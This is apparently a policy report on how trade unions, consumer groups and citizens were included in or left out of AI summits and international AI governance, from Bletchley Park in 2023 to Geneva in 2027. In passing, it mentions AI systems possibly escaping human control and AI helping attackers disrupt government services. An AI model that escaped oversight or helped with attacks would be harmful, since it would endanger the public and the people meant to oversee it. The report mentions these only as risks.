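These plans would give the public more information and experts more access, but they include no role for organised groups. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to call OpenAI's, much as Sunak had met the leaders of the same three companies in 2023. They were sensible people to consult about the warning in the letter, because the companies know more than anyone else about how far their models are improving themselves, and a consumer group could add very little. Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, and a decision on whether to slow its development belongs with them.

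The case for consulting other groups is stronger once the damage reaches people. In the week before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said the evidence suggested that AI had helped the attackers. He asked the department for an "expert-led review" of the lessons for the rest of government. Engineers can establish how the attackers got in, but to find out which claimants went without money and whether they could reach anyone who could help, the reviewers would do well to ask the advice charities those claimants turned to.

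## The AI Safety Summit of November 2023

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The guest list included about 120 governments, companies, universities and other bodies, but not the TUC, whose member unions represent 5.5 million people. Because the summit lasted only two days, groups left out could not ask again a month later, as they could with the Taskforce.

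### A small meeting by design

Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's board and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Summit, explained the guest list on X, as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported. About a hundred places would be split roughly equally among government ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. The organisers would invite far fewer people than a United Nations climate conference does because Bletchley Park is small and they wanted a tightly focused discussion.

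Many start-ups and investors had also asked to come, but Clifford said that only companies "building the most powerful models" would attend. He said the aim was to make sure that companies with potentially dangerous systems faced proper scrutiny, and denied that it was to protect the leading firms from competition.

The guest list was narrow because the Summit's subject was narrow. In September the UK government had set five objectives, including a shared understanding of the risks from "frontier AI" (the most capable models) and agreement on what companies should do about them. As an example of such a risk, it described a model giving people information they could use to make a biological weapon. Rishi Sunak said on 26 October that nobody needed to lose sleep over the most extreme risks yet, but that governments should start work on them because the consequences would be so serious. He wanted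 the Summit to produce the first international statement on the subject.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the declaration and other early achievements partly to the summits' unusual format. This isn't a wholly independent view, since one of the paper's 30 authors, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI in 2023 and is now a director of the AI Security Institute. It is still plausible, because ministers may well speak more freely to 100 people than to 10,000.

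The government published the Bletchley Declaration on the Summit's first morning. Diplomats had agreed the wording before the Summit began, so the number of people in the room can't have made much difference to it. Keeping the meeting small may have helped the discussions, but it is a poor reason for excluding other groups from the negotiations over the text.

### Twenty-four events beforehand

The government invited those without a place at the Summit to give their views in advance. It worked with six official partners: the Royal Society (the national academy for science), the British Academy (the national academy for the humanities and social sciences), the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the Founders Forum (a network of entrepreneurs) and the British Standards Institution (which publishes technical standards). None of the six exists to speak for workers or consumers. All but the Founders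 Forum and the British Standards Institution also had places at the Summit.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarises these discussions. It records 24 events, with ministers at most of them. Hundreds of people and organisations took part, and more sent questions online. The events included a roundtable for chief executives and others for venture capital firms and think tanks. Ministers also met charities and community groups, but the summary doesn't mention trade unions or consumer organisations.

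Participants at these events made many points that a union would welcome. They worried about jobs, discrimination, fraud and the power of large companies, and some thought that the government should hear more from the public and civil society. Nobody can tell how many participants held these views, because a statement in the summary might reflect the opinion of many people or of one. The government warned that the summary was neither its own policy nor "a consensus stakeholder view". The organisers had not asked anyone for evidence or tested whether participants agreed with each other, and they could not include every view.

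The summary is an honest record of a conversation, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants to hold the government to what it heard. A warning about job losses from a union with a million members would look the same in it as a passing remark from an investor. The government also made an exception to its own caution by writing that participants "broadly agreed" with the risks the Summit was going to address. It had no basis for this claim because it had not tried to find out whether people agreed.

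Most of the engagement also came late. Michelle Donelan held her roundtable with civil society groups only days before the government published its five objectives on 4 September, and formal engagement began after publication. Participants could comment on how to pursue the objectives but had little chance to propose others.

The summary's one promise that would have mattered to equality groups was that the new AI Safety Institute would look at a wide range of risks, including "social harms like bias and disinformation". When ministers removed bias from the institute's remit in February 2025, the people who had raised it at these events had no formal role that entitled them to ask why.

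### Who was on the list

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains 27 other governments, seven international organisations, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 entries under "academia and civil society". The table sorts those 46 by main activity.

| Kind of organisation | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their departments | 17 | Berkman Center (Harvard), Blavatnik School of Government, Columbia, ETH AI Center, Liverpool John Moores, National University of Cordoba, National University of Singapore, Oxford Internet Institute, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, Stanford, Université de Montréal, University College Cork, Birmingham, California (Berkeley), Oxford, Southern California, Virginia |
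| Research institutes, academies and think tanks | 18 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, AI Now Institute, Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Cohere for AI, Collective Intelligence Project, Institute for Advanced Study, Mila, Partnership on AI, RAND, Real ML, Responsible AI UK, Royal Society, Technology Innovation Institute |
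| AI safety bodies and a major funder of them | 7 | Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| Rights and digital campaign groups | 4 | African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation |

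Some of these classifications are debatable. The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute both do research and press for changes in the law, and moving them to the last row would raise that row's count to six. The African Commission is an official body of the African Union, so a stricter classification would exclude it. Under any classification, none of the 46 is a trade union, a general consumer group or an advice service, and none mainly represents disabled people, migrants or benefit claimants.

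The heading also covers some organisations that are neither academic nor part of civil society in the usual sense. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British government body that funds research. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company with its own entry among the 40. Conversely, Apollo Research and EleutherAI, both non-profits, are wrongly listed with the companies. The 46 guests listed under "academia and civil society" do not amount to a strong civic presence.

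The organisers applied their rule on companies loosely. Sony, Salesforce, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the defence firm Helsing all attended, although none was known for building the most powerful models. Their presence may have been useful, because firms that deploy AI know things that its developers don't, but unions also know how companies deploy AI. techUK represented the industry as a whole, but no equivalent body represented its workers or customers.

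Previous contact with officials seems to have helped organisations get onto the summit list. At least six of the Taskforce's 11 partner organisations were on it, counting ARC Evals as part of the Alignment Research Center, where it began. The government may simply have wanted the same expertise in both places, but it published no selection criteria, so an organisation that was left out could not find out whether it had been rejected or never considered.

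A list of organisations is limited evidence because it doesn't show who spoke or for how long. Several of the universities were probably there because the organisers wanted a particular scientist. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI, may have had more effect in one session than a dozen delegates who didn't speak. But it attended by invitation and had no guaranteed place at the next summit.

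### The open letter

Two days before the Summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity". The TUC organised the letter with Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a powerful say over data and AI.

The signatories complained that the Summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They wanted these groups to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed. They also called the Summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of harm that was already happening included workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants judged by their postcode,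 and discredited software for predicting crime.

The signatories were an unusually broad coalition. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the organisers' press release, lists union federations from Europe and the United States, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* adds British unions including Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists. It also names two former heads of the government's outside advisory bodies: Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, who had been interim chair of a data ethics board that ministers disbanded that September.

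The letter is good evidence of what organised groups wanted. Its signatories included federations with tens of millions of members, but it doesn't show that those members shared its view of frontier AI or had heard of the Summit. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed even though they had places at Bletchley, so the objections didn't come only from groups that hadn't been invited.

The complaint about scope is weaker in one respect since the AI Security Institute's warning to the prime minister in November 2026, which made extreme risks harder to call remote. The government was right to hold an international meeting on them in 2023, but that didn't mean everyday harms could wait. Companies that contributed to the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the Summit, asked the government to give priority to public concerns about the present effects of AI while also preparing for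 extreme risks. They had their own reason for this, since they hoped it would encourage people to adopt the technology.

The complaint about exclusion doesn't depend on which risks matter most, because patients and hospital staff would be among those harmed if AI systems escaped human control or helped someone attack a hospital. But the summit's scope did make civil society groups easier to leave out. Holding a meeting about shift-scheduling software without a union would have looked absurd, but officials could assume that a union had little to add to one about biological weapons. Because the choice of subject largely determined who was invited, influence over the agenda is at least as valuable to an outside group as a seat at the meeting.

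The government did not have to answer the letter, so its position has to be drawn from what ministers and officials said elsewhere. In its summary of the 24 events, the government said that places were limited, that it had therefore gathered views beforehand, and that it had welcomed discussion of the "broadest possible impacts" of AI even though the Summit was mainly about frontier risks. Sunak had defended the attention to extreme risks in his speech of 26 October. These statements answer the complaint about scope fairly well. They also explain why few civil society groups could attend the Summit at Bletchley, but not why no union was among them.

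The summit did address some of the subjects raised in the letter. One of the first day's roundtables dealt with the effects of frontier AI on society, including elections, crime, bias and inequality between countries. Afterwards, several civil society attendees issued a joint statement asking governments to put regulation of well-established harms first. They also acknowledged that the organisers had invited only a small part of civil society, and that the signatories could not speak for all the communities that AI affects.

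### The AI Fringe

The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November in London and elsewhere in the country, separately from the Summit. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised it to give a platform to communities that debates about AI usually leave out. Anyone could follow its discussions, which covered subjects the Summit did not, such as skills, creative work and the everyday use of AI in public services.

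The Fringe's 24 partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and Workday, which sells software for managing and recruiting staff. Civil society partners included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Open Data Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body. No trade union or consumer group was among the 24, or among the six organisations whose views made up the civil society chapter of the Fringe's report. The TUC and the other organisers of the open letter spoke at another London event that week, the AI and Society Forum.

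That chapter criticised "an absence of public and civil society voices" in decisions about AI policy. It called for including them in the work of the technology department, the central AI risk function and the AI Safety Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute had named much the same bodies in July, but it also edited the chapter, so the chapter is not independent support. The Fringe's organisers found it encouraging that the government's 2024 response to the White Paper consultation covered some of the same issues, such as bias, privacy and skills, but the White Paper had covered those issues before the Fringe existed.

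*AI and the Commons* (2024), by the European think tank Open Future, is more critical. It describes the Fringe as an attempt to make a closed summit more inclusive, but one that invited mostly businesses and non-profits. The public was still left out, and Connected by Data had set up a panel to address this.

### The People's Panel on AI

Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research director, had the idea for the People's Panel on AI about six weeks before the Summit, after listening to a podcast about the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a complicated ballot measure and explains it to everyone else. In *People's Panel on AI Progress Update*, Davies (2023) proposed that a similar group study the Summit and the Fringe and report what it thought. The group couldn't get into the Summit, so it would work from the official broadcasts and published statements.

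The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in choosing people by lot, drew the members from more than 490 people who had expressed interest. It used a stratified random sample, choosing people at random within targets for age, sex, ethnicity, region, local deprivation, urban or rural residence, and knowledge of AI. The organisers set a higher target for ethnic minorities. They also accepted more retired people than a strict match would give, because few others could spare most of a week at such short notice. Twelve people joined the first online meeting and eleven completed the process. They included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and a tearoom owner.

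Accounts of its length range from "four days" to "almost a week". The members had a two-hour introduction online, then met in London from Tuesday to Friday, starting with a half-day and ending with a presentation on Friday afternoon. That suggests about 25 hours each, excluding evenings. One member, Janet, recalled that they were waking at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day.

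They went to Fringe sessions at the British Library, questioned experts, tried out generative AI, had one-to-one conversations with scientists and watched the broadcast from Bletchley. On the last morning they settled seven recommendations, for

- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south;
- a British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making", informed by experts, industry and civil society;
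- a campaign to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities;
- training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps with money from employers;
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on as part of it;
- inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs;
- openness at all times, for instance through a "black box flight recorder" that investigators could open after something went wrong.

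Most of these recommendations are about who should take part in decisions and leave the decisions themselves for later, perhaps because the panel had less than a week. The flight recorder proposal is more specific and has held up well. Three years later the government was still working out how to record near misses involving AI, a problem this group of mostly non-specialists had already identified. The panel also wanted binding law, with penalties for companies that broke it.

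Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, recall that most members began the week with fear and grew more hopeful as they learned what the systems of the time could not do. A survey can't produce this sort of change, but the process also gives organisers some influence over the result. People who spend a week at an event with AI companies among its partners may leave with a more favourable view of AI than people who spend it with workers dismissed by software. An advisory group from civil society, research and philanthropy helped to choose the sessions and experts, which should have limited the problem.

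The Mozilla Foundation was the panel's main funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery also contributed. Connected by Data (2024) described the panel's cost as a small share of the whole event's budget and encouraged other hosts to plan for it. But this cost was slightly lower than it would otherwise have been, because the Fringe had already paid for the venue and found most of the speakers. A government running a panel on its own would have to pay for the venue and speakers as well as facilitators, selection, travel and hotel rooms.

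Anna Beckett carried out an independent evaluation, funded by the Ada Lovelace Institute. The funding was less independent than the evaluator, because the institute had also helped to fund the panel and had two people on its advisory group. The panel's traceable influence was mostly outside government. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* records that members opened techUK's annual ethics conference that December, and that three of them joined a session with more than 40 people from 11 businesses. According to UKAIRS, a British AI research symposium, the panel later guided a research project on including the public in AI, and was most involved in an online comic about the subject.

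These are real results for a project that began as a rough note, but they fall far short of a central role in decision making. The audience at the panel's final session seems to have been impressed, and one person was particularly struck by the recommendation on work because it mentioned training and taxes. None of this shows that a minister changed a policy, and Open Future found it hard to imagine such panels' recommendations having a direct political effect. The government did not take up the proposal to continue the panel, so Connected by Data had to look for other funding.

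The panel is good evidence that ordinary people can follow a debate on AI governance and contribute to it quickly, despite the objection that the subject is too technical for them. But it was too small to replace organised groups. If one person in ten belongs to a particular group, the chance that a random panel of 11 includes none of them is 0.9^11, or about 31%. For a group that makes up one person in fifty, the chance is about 80%. Organisers can set targets to guarantee places for some groups, but only for a few when there are 11 seats.

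Margaret Colling, a panel member, later said that she and the others had felt like "powerful representatives of our various communities". They were representative in the sense that the organisers had chosen them to resemble the country. Although Colling could describe what worried her neighbours, they had not chosen her to represent them, so she could not have told the government that they would accept a compromise.

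The panel's organisers, Tennison and Davies, did not think it could do everything, so they wanted unions, patient associations, school governors and local groups to hold similar discussions where AI was being introduced. These organisations already have ways of consulting people and, unlike a panel that has disbanded, can campaign when an employer or a hospital won't listen.

The Summit did not create a regular route for either kind of participation. Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* reported that Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a conference the following spring that she knew of no consultation process that meaningfully engaged citizens on matters like AI. The sociologist Karen Gregory made a similar point there about workers, saying that a delivery rider in Edinburgh knows where every pothole is but has no way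 to get riders' knowledge to a regulator.

By 2026, two of the people involved had roles closer to government. Jeni Tennison, who founded Connected by Data, and Adam Cantwell-Corn, who had helped coordinate the open letter, were on the Responsible AI Advisory Panel.

### What a formal channel would have contained

If the government had accepted the Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendation in July 2023 and written a formal, funded channel for civil society into the Summit's terms of reference, it would have had about four months to make the channel work.

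The organisers could have begun by publishing rules for choosing the guests. They might have reserved 12 of the 120 places for organisations whose members or clients are affected by AI, invited applications, and given a short reason for each choice. This need not have made the meeting any bigger. Oxford and its departments account for three entries on the guest list and Stanford for two, so a limit of one each would have freed three places, enough for the TUC, Consumers International and a disability organisation. This limit might have excluded a scientist the Summit needed, so the organisers would have had to allow exceptions, but they would at least have had to explain them.

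The 12 groups would have needed a say over the agenda in August, before the government published its objectives. They could have had the right to propose one session within the summit's subject, frontier AI, though they couldn't reasonably have expected to change that subject to hiring software. A session on how hospitals and their staff should prepare for a cyberattack that uses AI, for example, would have drawn on what the groups' members know and suited the government's purpose.

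Payment matters even for a two-day event, because most of the work comes before it. If each of the 12 groups had spent ten days reading papers and consulting its members, paying each group £300 a day would have cost £36,000 in total, plus travel. Large unions could have managed without the money, but a small charity would probably have declined to attend or sent someone who hadn't had time to read the papers.

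Access to drafts would have been the hardest part to arrange, because governments negotiate in private and a leaked paragraph might have put off a country whose signature Britain wanted. But keeping everything secret doesn't prevent leaks. That October a campaign group called The Citizens held a rival "People's Summit for AI Safety", where participants attacked a leaked idea for a global network to coordinate AI policy. According to The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), one speaker warned against a body that would let AI companies "grade their own homework". He may have been right, but he was responding to a rumour. Officials could have shown the 12 groups Britain's own proposed wording in confidence a few weeks ahead, withheld other countries' amendments, and excluded any group that leaked the text.

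The last element is a written reply. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal by Davies, asks the organisers of international meetings to create "docking points", where they commit to hearing and considering the conclusions of public deliberations around the world. Such a commitment is hard to check unless somebody has to write down the result. Ofcom has 90 days to answer an eligible super-complaint, and the government could have given itself the same time to answer each of the groups' proposals with reasons. It could have told the TUC whether British negotiators had ever put forward a sentence about workers' rights, even if it couldn't have explained why 27 other countries disliked it.

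## Later AI summits and other international bodies

Attendance at the AI summits grew from about 100 people at Bletchley in 2023 to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi in 2026. Organised groups' influence over the summits' decisions grew much less, because the host still set the agenda and governments negotiated the text among themselves. Trade unions have a firmer position at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an older body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD lets unions comment on draft AI policies.

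### Seoul and Paris

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day. Ministers met in Seoul on the second day, joined by companies and some academics and civil society groups. The hosts issued the invitations, and diplomats handled the governments' statements.

The best-known result was a set of promises by companies. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* recounts that sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for "intolerable" risk and not release models that exceeded them. Several of the companies have published frameworks, so Bot Populi is too harsh in calling these empty promises that never saw the light of day, but the companies chose the thresholds themselves. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", they involved civil society and the public in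 assessing risks, so a company that involved nobody could keep the promise by saying so.

France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and tried harder to gather views in advance. In an online consultation the previous autumn, more than 10,000 people suggested ideas and voted on each other's. About 200 organisations and experts gave their views separately. Unlike Britain's summary of its discussions in 2023, the votes gave some idea of how many people supported each suggestion. But the voters had chosen to take part, so they didn't necessarily resemble the public. The negotiators also had no duty to tell them what had become of their ideas.

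France also gave outsiders places on a steering committee and in working groups. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judge that these had "variable impact" and note that access to the main summit was restricted. About 60 countries signed the final statement, which supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Britain did not sign, so a British union that had argued successfully for the passage on jobs would still have lacked its own government's endorsement of it. The government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

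### New Delhi

India's summit in February 2026 was the first that people could attend without an invitation. The Indian government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, and it accredited events that other organisations ran. Civil society groups held sessions both within the main programme and around it. Hickok and colleagues helped run one of the side events, which brought together more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

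The complaints about access concern the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to an audience that included heads of state and senior executives. According to Hickok and colleagues, civil society was not permitted to attend. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House's science office. She also pointed out that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She was speaking on a panel held in a distant room as the last session of the last day.

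These writers all want civil society to have a larger role, but they agree that it was excluded and are unlikely to have invented it. Security may explain part of the exclusion, because an event attended by heads of state can't be open to everyone. It doesn't explain why the organisers found room for technology executives but not for a few people from unions or charities.

Hickok and colleagues say of the summit's arrangements that "the contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted". The Indian government had opened its summit more widely than any previous host, but civil society groups had no formal channel, so the government could still exclude them on the most important day.

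More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi Declaration. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes the declaration's framework as non-binding, with commitments both to involve a range of groups and to respect national sovereignty. A government that does not want to consult its unions could easily cite the sovereignty commitment as a reason not to. Hickok and colleagues add that the declaration falls short on human rights and creates no way of tracking whether countries keep their promises.

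Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, wrote in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that it left India "with a sense of unease" about how close the hosts seemed to the companies whose investment they wanted. In *Reframing Impact*, an essay about the summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether groups like itself should engage at all. Its doubt is reasonable if attending mainly makes a trade fair look respectable. But a small group that stays away gives up its chance to meet ministers and other campaigners, and its absence would hardly be noticed among 600,000 other attendees.

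### The next summit, in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as the government's delegate for the summit. A series of events called "Road to Geneva" will include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The United Arab Emirates is set to host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

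The Swiss started asking for views more than a year before the 2027 Geneva summit, whereas Britain began formal engagement about two months before the Bletchley meeting. At the Swiss government's request, the foundation ICT4Peace (2026) organised a first workshop with 40 participants from government, business, universities and civil society. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* adds that the organisers received 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. The resulting report reached the Swiss authorities on 13 April 2026, while the summit's format and scope were still open.

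In May the communications office co-hosted an online workshop with two organisations that campaign for wider participation, the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), more than 65 participants from five regions asked for a say in choosing the subjects, an account of how their suggestions affected decisions, and a public register of the promises made at the summit, listing the person responsible and the deadline for each.

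A register would fill a gap, because the summits have no permanent secretariat that an organisation could ask what became of a promise made in Seoul. Swiss officials told the workshop that they hoped to give the series more continuity. By August they had announced consultations, but not a right to propose agenda items or see drafts. The consultations could have real influence if the Swiss choose the agenda early and publish their reasons, but the early start will have achieved little if they settle it in the last few weeks, as Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* warns previous hosts have tended to do.

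### How a union gets hold of an OECD draft

Unions have a standing advisory role at the OECD, so they don't depend on an invitation from each year's host. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) dates from 1948, when it advised on the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe, and the OECD has recognised it as the representative of organised labour since the early 1960s. Business has a matching committee, usually called Business at OECD. Civil society groups that work on digital policy have had their own advisory council since 2008, but its role is limited to that field.

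Suppose the OECD decides to write guidance for governments on hiring software. TUAC's involvement would usually go like this:

1. Governments agree a programme of work for the OECD's committees. TUAC can suggest subjects, and has regular meetings with senior officials and national ambassadors at which to press for them.
2. OECD staff write a draft for the governments' delegates. TUAC receives it too, as does the business committee.
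3. TUAC's small staff in Paris send the draft to member federations, which include Britain's TUC, and ask for comments. The TUC might point out that the draft tells employers to inform applicants about the software but not how to challenge a rejection.
4. TUAC combines the replies, sends in written comments and speaks at the committee's meeting, where delegates can question it.
5. Staff revise the draft and the governments decide, normally by consensus. TUAC has no vote, and delegates can hold part of a meeting in private.
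6. If the guidance is to become a formal OECD Recommendation, the governments' ambassadors adopt it in the organisation's council.

The second step is the most valuable. A union that has the draft can propose a sentence and see from the next version whether it was accepted, which even the guests at Bletchley had no right to do.

The OECD doesn't pay for any of this work. Union federations fund TUAC through their subscriptions, so British union members pay a tiny part of the cost, and companies and employers' federations fund the business committee in the same way. The civil society council has depended heavily on volunteers and its member groups' spare time. All three bodies can comment on drafts, but the council's volunteers may have to read them in their own time. In the terms used for Recommendation 10, the OECD's channel is formal but not funded, and it works best for groups that already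 have money.

There is some sign that formal participation affects the text of international agreements. Unions, businesses and civil society had members in the expert group that helped prepare the OECD's AI Principles of 2019. The principles ask governments to ensure a fair transition for workers "including through social dialogue", which means discussion between governments, employers and unions. A few weeks later, the G20 group of large economies adopted principles drawn from the OECD text, including that phrase. The phrase can't be credited to unions alone, because many OECD governments already favoured social dialogue. The principles are also not binding, so a union can't take an employer to court for ignoring them.

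The OECD's membership is another limit. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count only four members among the countries they study in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. Others, such as Brazil and Egypt, have signed up to the AI Principles without joining. Kenya is not a member, so a Kenyan union of people who label data for AI companies has no national delegation to lobby there.

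### A treaty drafted behind closed doors

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, let civil society into its AI treaty negotiations and then moved much of the work elsewhere. Its committee on AI began negotiating the treaty in 2022. Human rights groups, companies and academics could attend the full committee as observers, receive documents and comment.

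In January 2023 the committee created a drafting group open only to countries that might join the treaty. The United States had pressed for this because it didn't want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Observers could still comment when a draft came back to the full committee, but by then the governments had usually reached a deal, and an objection to one clause could reopen several others.

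Giving way on this was defensible, because the treaty would have been worth less without the United States, where the largest AI companies are. But governments could have kept the bargaining private and still published each draft with the reasons for major changes, so that observers could respond while the text could still change.

Civil society groups particularly wanted the treaty to cover companies as fully as governments and to have no broad exemption for national security, but they got neither. Each country must address the risks from private companies, but it can either apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or take other measures. No country has to apply the treaty to national security work. Powerful governments wanted these terms and might have insisted on them even with observers present, so the drafting group was not solely responsible.

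The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain signed it on the first day. Okolo and Raji note that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had joined the negotiations, but that no country from the regions they study had signed by July 2025. Those five governments had been entitled to a place in the drafting group, which shows that access to the drafting doesn't guarantee that a government will sign.

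### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, open to countries that belong to neither the OECD nor the Council of Europe. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess research on AI. The General Assembly appoints them as individuals on the secretary-general's recommendation, after an open call for candidates. A union's researcher could apply, but not as the union's representative. Individual membership suits a body meant to summarise evidence, provided its members know where to find evidence from workplaces as well as laboratories.

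The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments and other groups. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Outside groups can contribute their views, but the governments negotiate any common understandings that follow. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke at the Geneva meeting for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. He called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He also wanted the UN to set an example in its own practices.

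The Dialogue was one of three large meetings at the same conference centre that week, according to *Geneva AI Governance Week*, a notice from the IPU, the association of national parliaments. A charity could reach all three with one flight, but if it could afford to send only one person, that person couldn't attend sessions held at the same time.

### Who can afford to come

One of the three, the AI for Good summit, charges for entry. *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that runs the summit, says civil society delegations get in free, with two passes for each organisation accredited at the UN's Geneva office. Organisations based outside Geneva still need flights, visas and several nights' accommodation in one of the world's most expensive cities.

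At the Global Network Initiative's workshop, the most consistent request was for travel funding. Participants said that governments refuse visas, and that the organisations doing the most relevant work on AI's effects can rarely afford a trip to a city like Geneva. These are the accounts of 65 people who care about the subject, and they do not show how many others stayed away. But participants were still making the request after four summits, which suggests that any help from earlier hosts was not enough.

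Travel grants would cost little compared with a summit's overall budget. The Geneva summit's budget is close to six million Swiss francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). One per cent of that, about 60,000 francs, would bring 20 people to Geneva at 3,000 francs each. The Swiss government has said that sponsors must have no influence over the event. It could similarly commit not to influence the people whose travel it funds, so that they can criticise the hosts without risking their grants.

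Staff are a bigger expense than flights. A charity in Lusaka that wanted to follow the Geneva summit, the UN's Dialogue and the OECD's work would need someone to read drafts, consult members and answer emails all year. The Latin American participants at the workshop complained of "summit proliferation" because each new meeting takes time from the same few people, while a large technology company can assign a specialist to each process. Hickok and colleagues make a similar point about the unpredictable choice of hosts, since an organisation can't raise money in time for a summit if it learns the place and subject only a year beforehand.

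Okolo and Raji propose that governments in poorer countries create funds for travel, local research and policy work, so that their own civil society groups and academics can take part. This would make those groups less dependent on wealthy hosts and foreign foundations. But it would let a government choose which of its critics could afford to go abroad. A union in conflict with its labour ministry, for example, would be better off with money from the host or from an independent fund.

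Okolo and Raji also want regional centres for AI governance in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. A summit in Kigali in April 2025 attracted more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries and led to a declaration that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. Regional meetings are cheaper to attend and their agendas are more likely to fit local concerns, but the companies and governments that control the most capable models may not attend. Joining remotely is cheaper still, and participants at the May workshop asked for it. However, it is hard for remote participants to talk informally with ministers, and only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

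### Counting the channels

The Global Index on Responsible AI, which a South African think tank publishes, compares how 135 countries govern AI. Researchers in each country collected documents covering November 2023 to September 2025. One of the index's 38 indicators concerns the ways in which governments include civil society organisations. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, set out how they score it, by combining the answers to three questions:

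- Did the government consult civil society when it drafted its national AI policy?
- Does the policy provide for continuing participation or oversight?
- Are any such arrangements working in practice?

For the second question, the researchers also look at whether the policy covers diversity and inclusion, accountability, and the availability of resources. Each earns 1 point for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no, and the researchers average the three scores. A policy that guaranteed a diverse membership, mentioned accountability only vaguely and offered no money would get (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.5. If the policy is only a draft, they halve the score for its provisions.

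The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that 73 of the 135 countries had a national AI policy or equivalent, but only 36 of the 135 (27%) had working arrangements for civil society to take part in AI governance.

Britain came seventh overall, but its rank is a very weak measure of how it treats civil society. The overall score is the average of five equally weighted areas, and civil society counts for 10% of each. The indicator on government mechanisms makes up that 10% in only one area, so it is worth 2 points out of 100. A country could exclude civil society completely and still finish near the top. The research period also ended before the British government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met, in March 2026.

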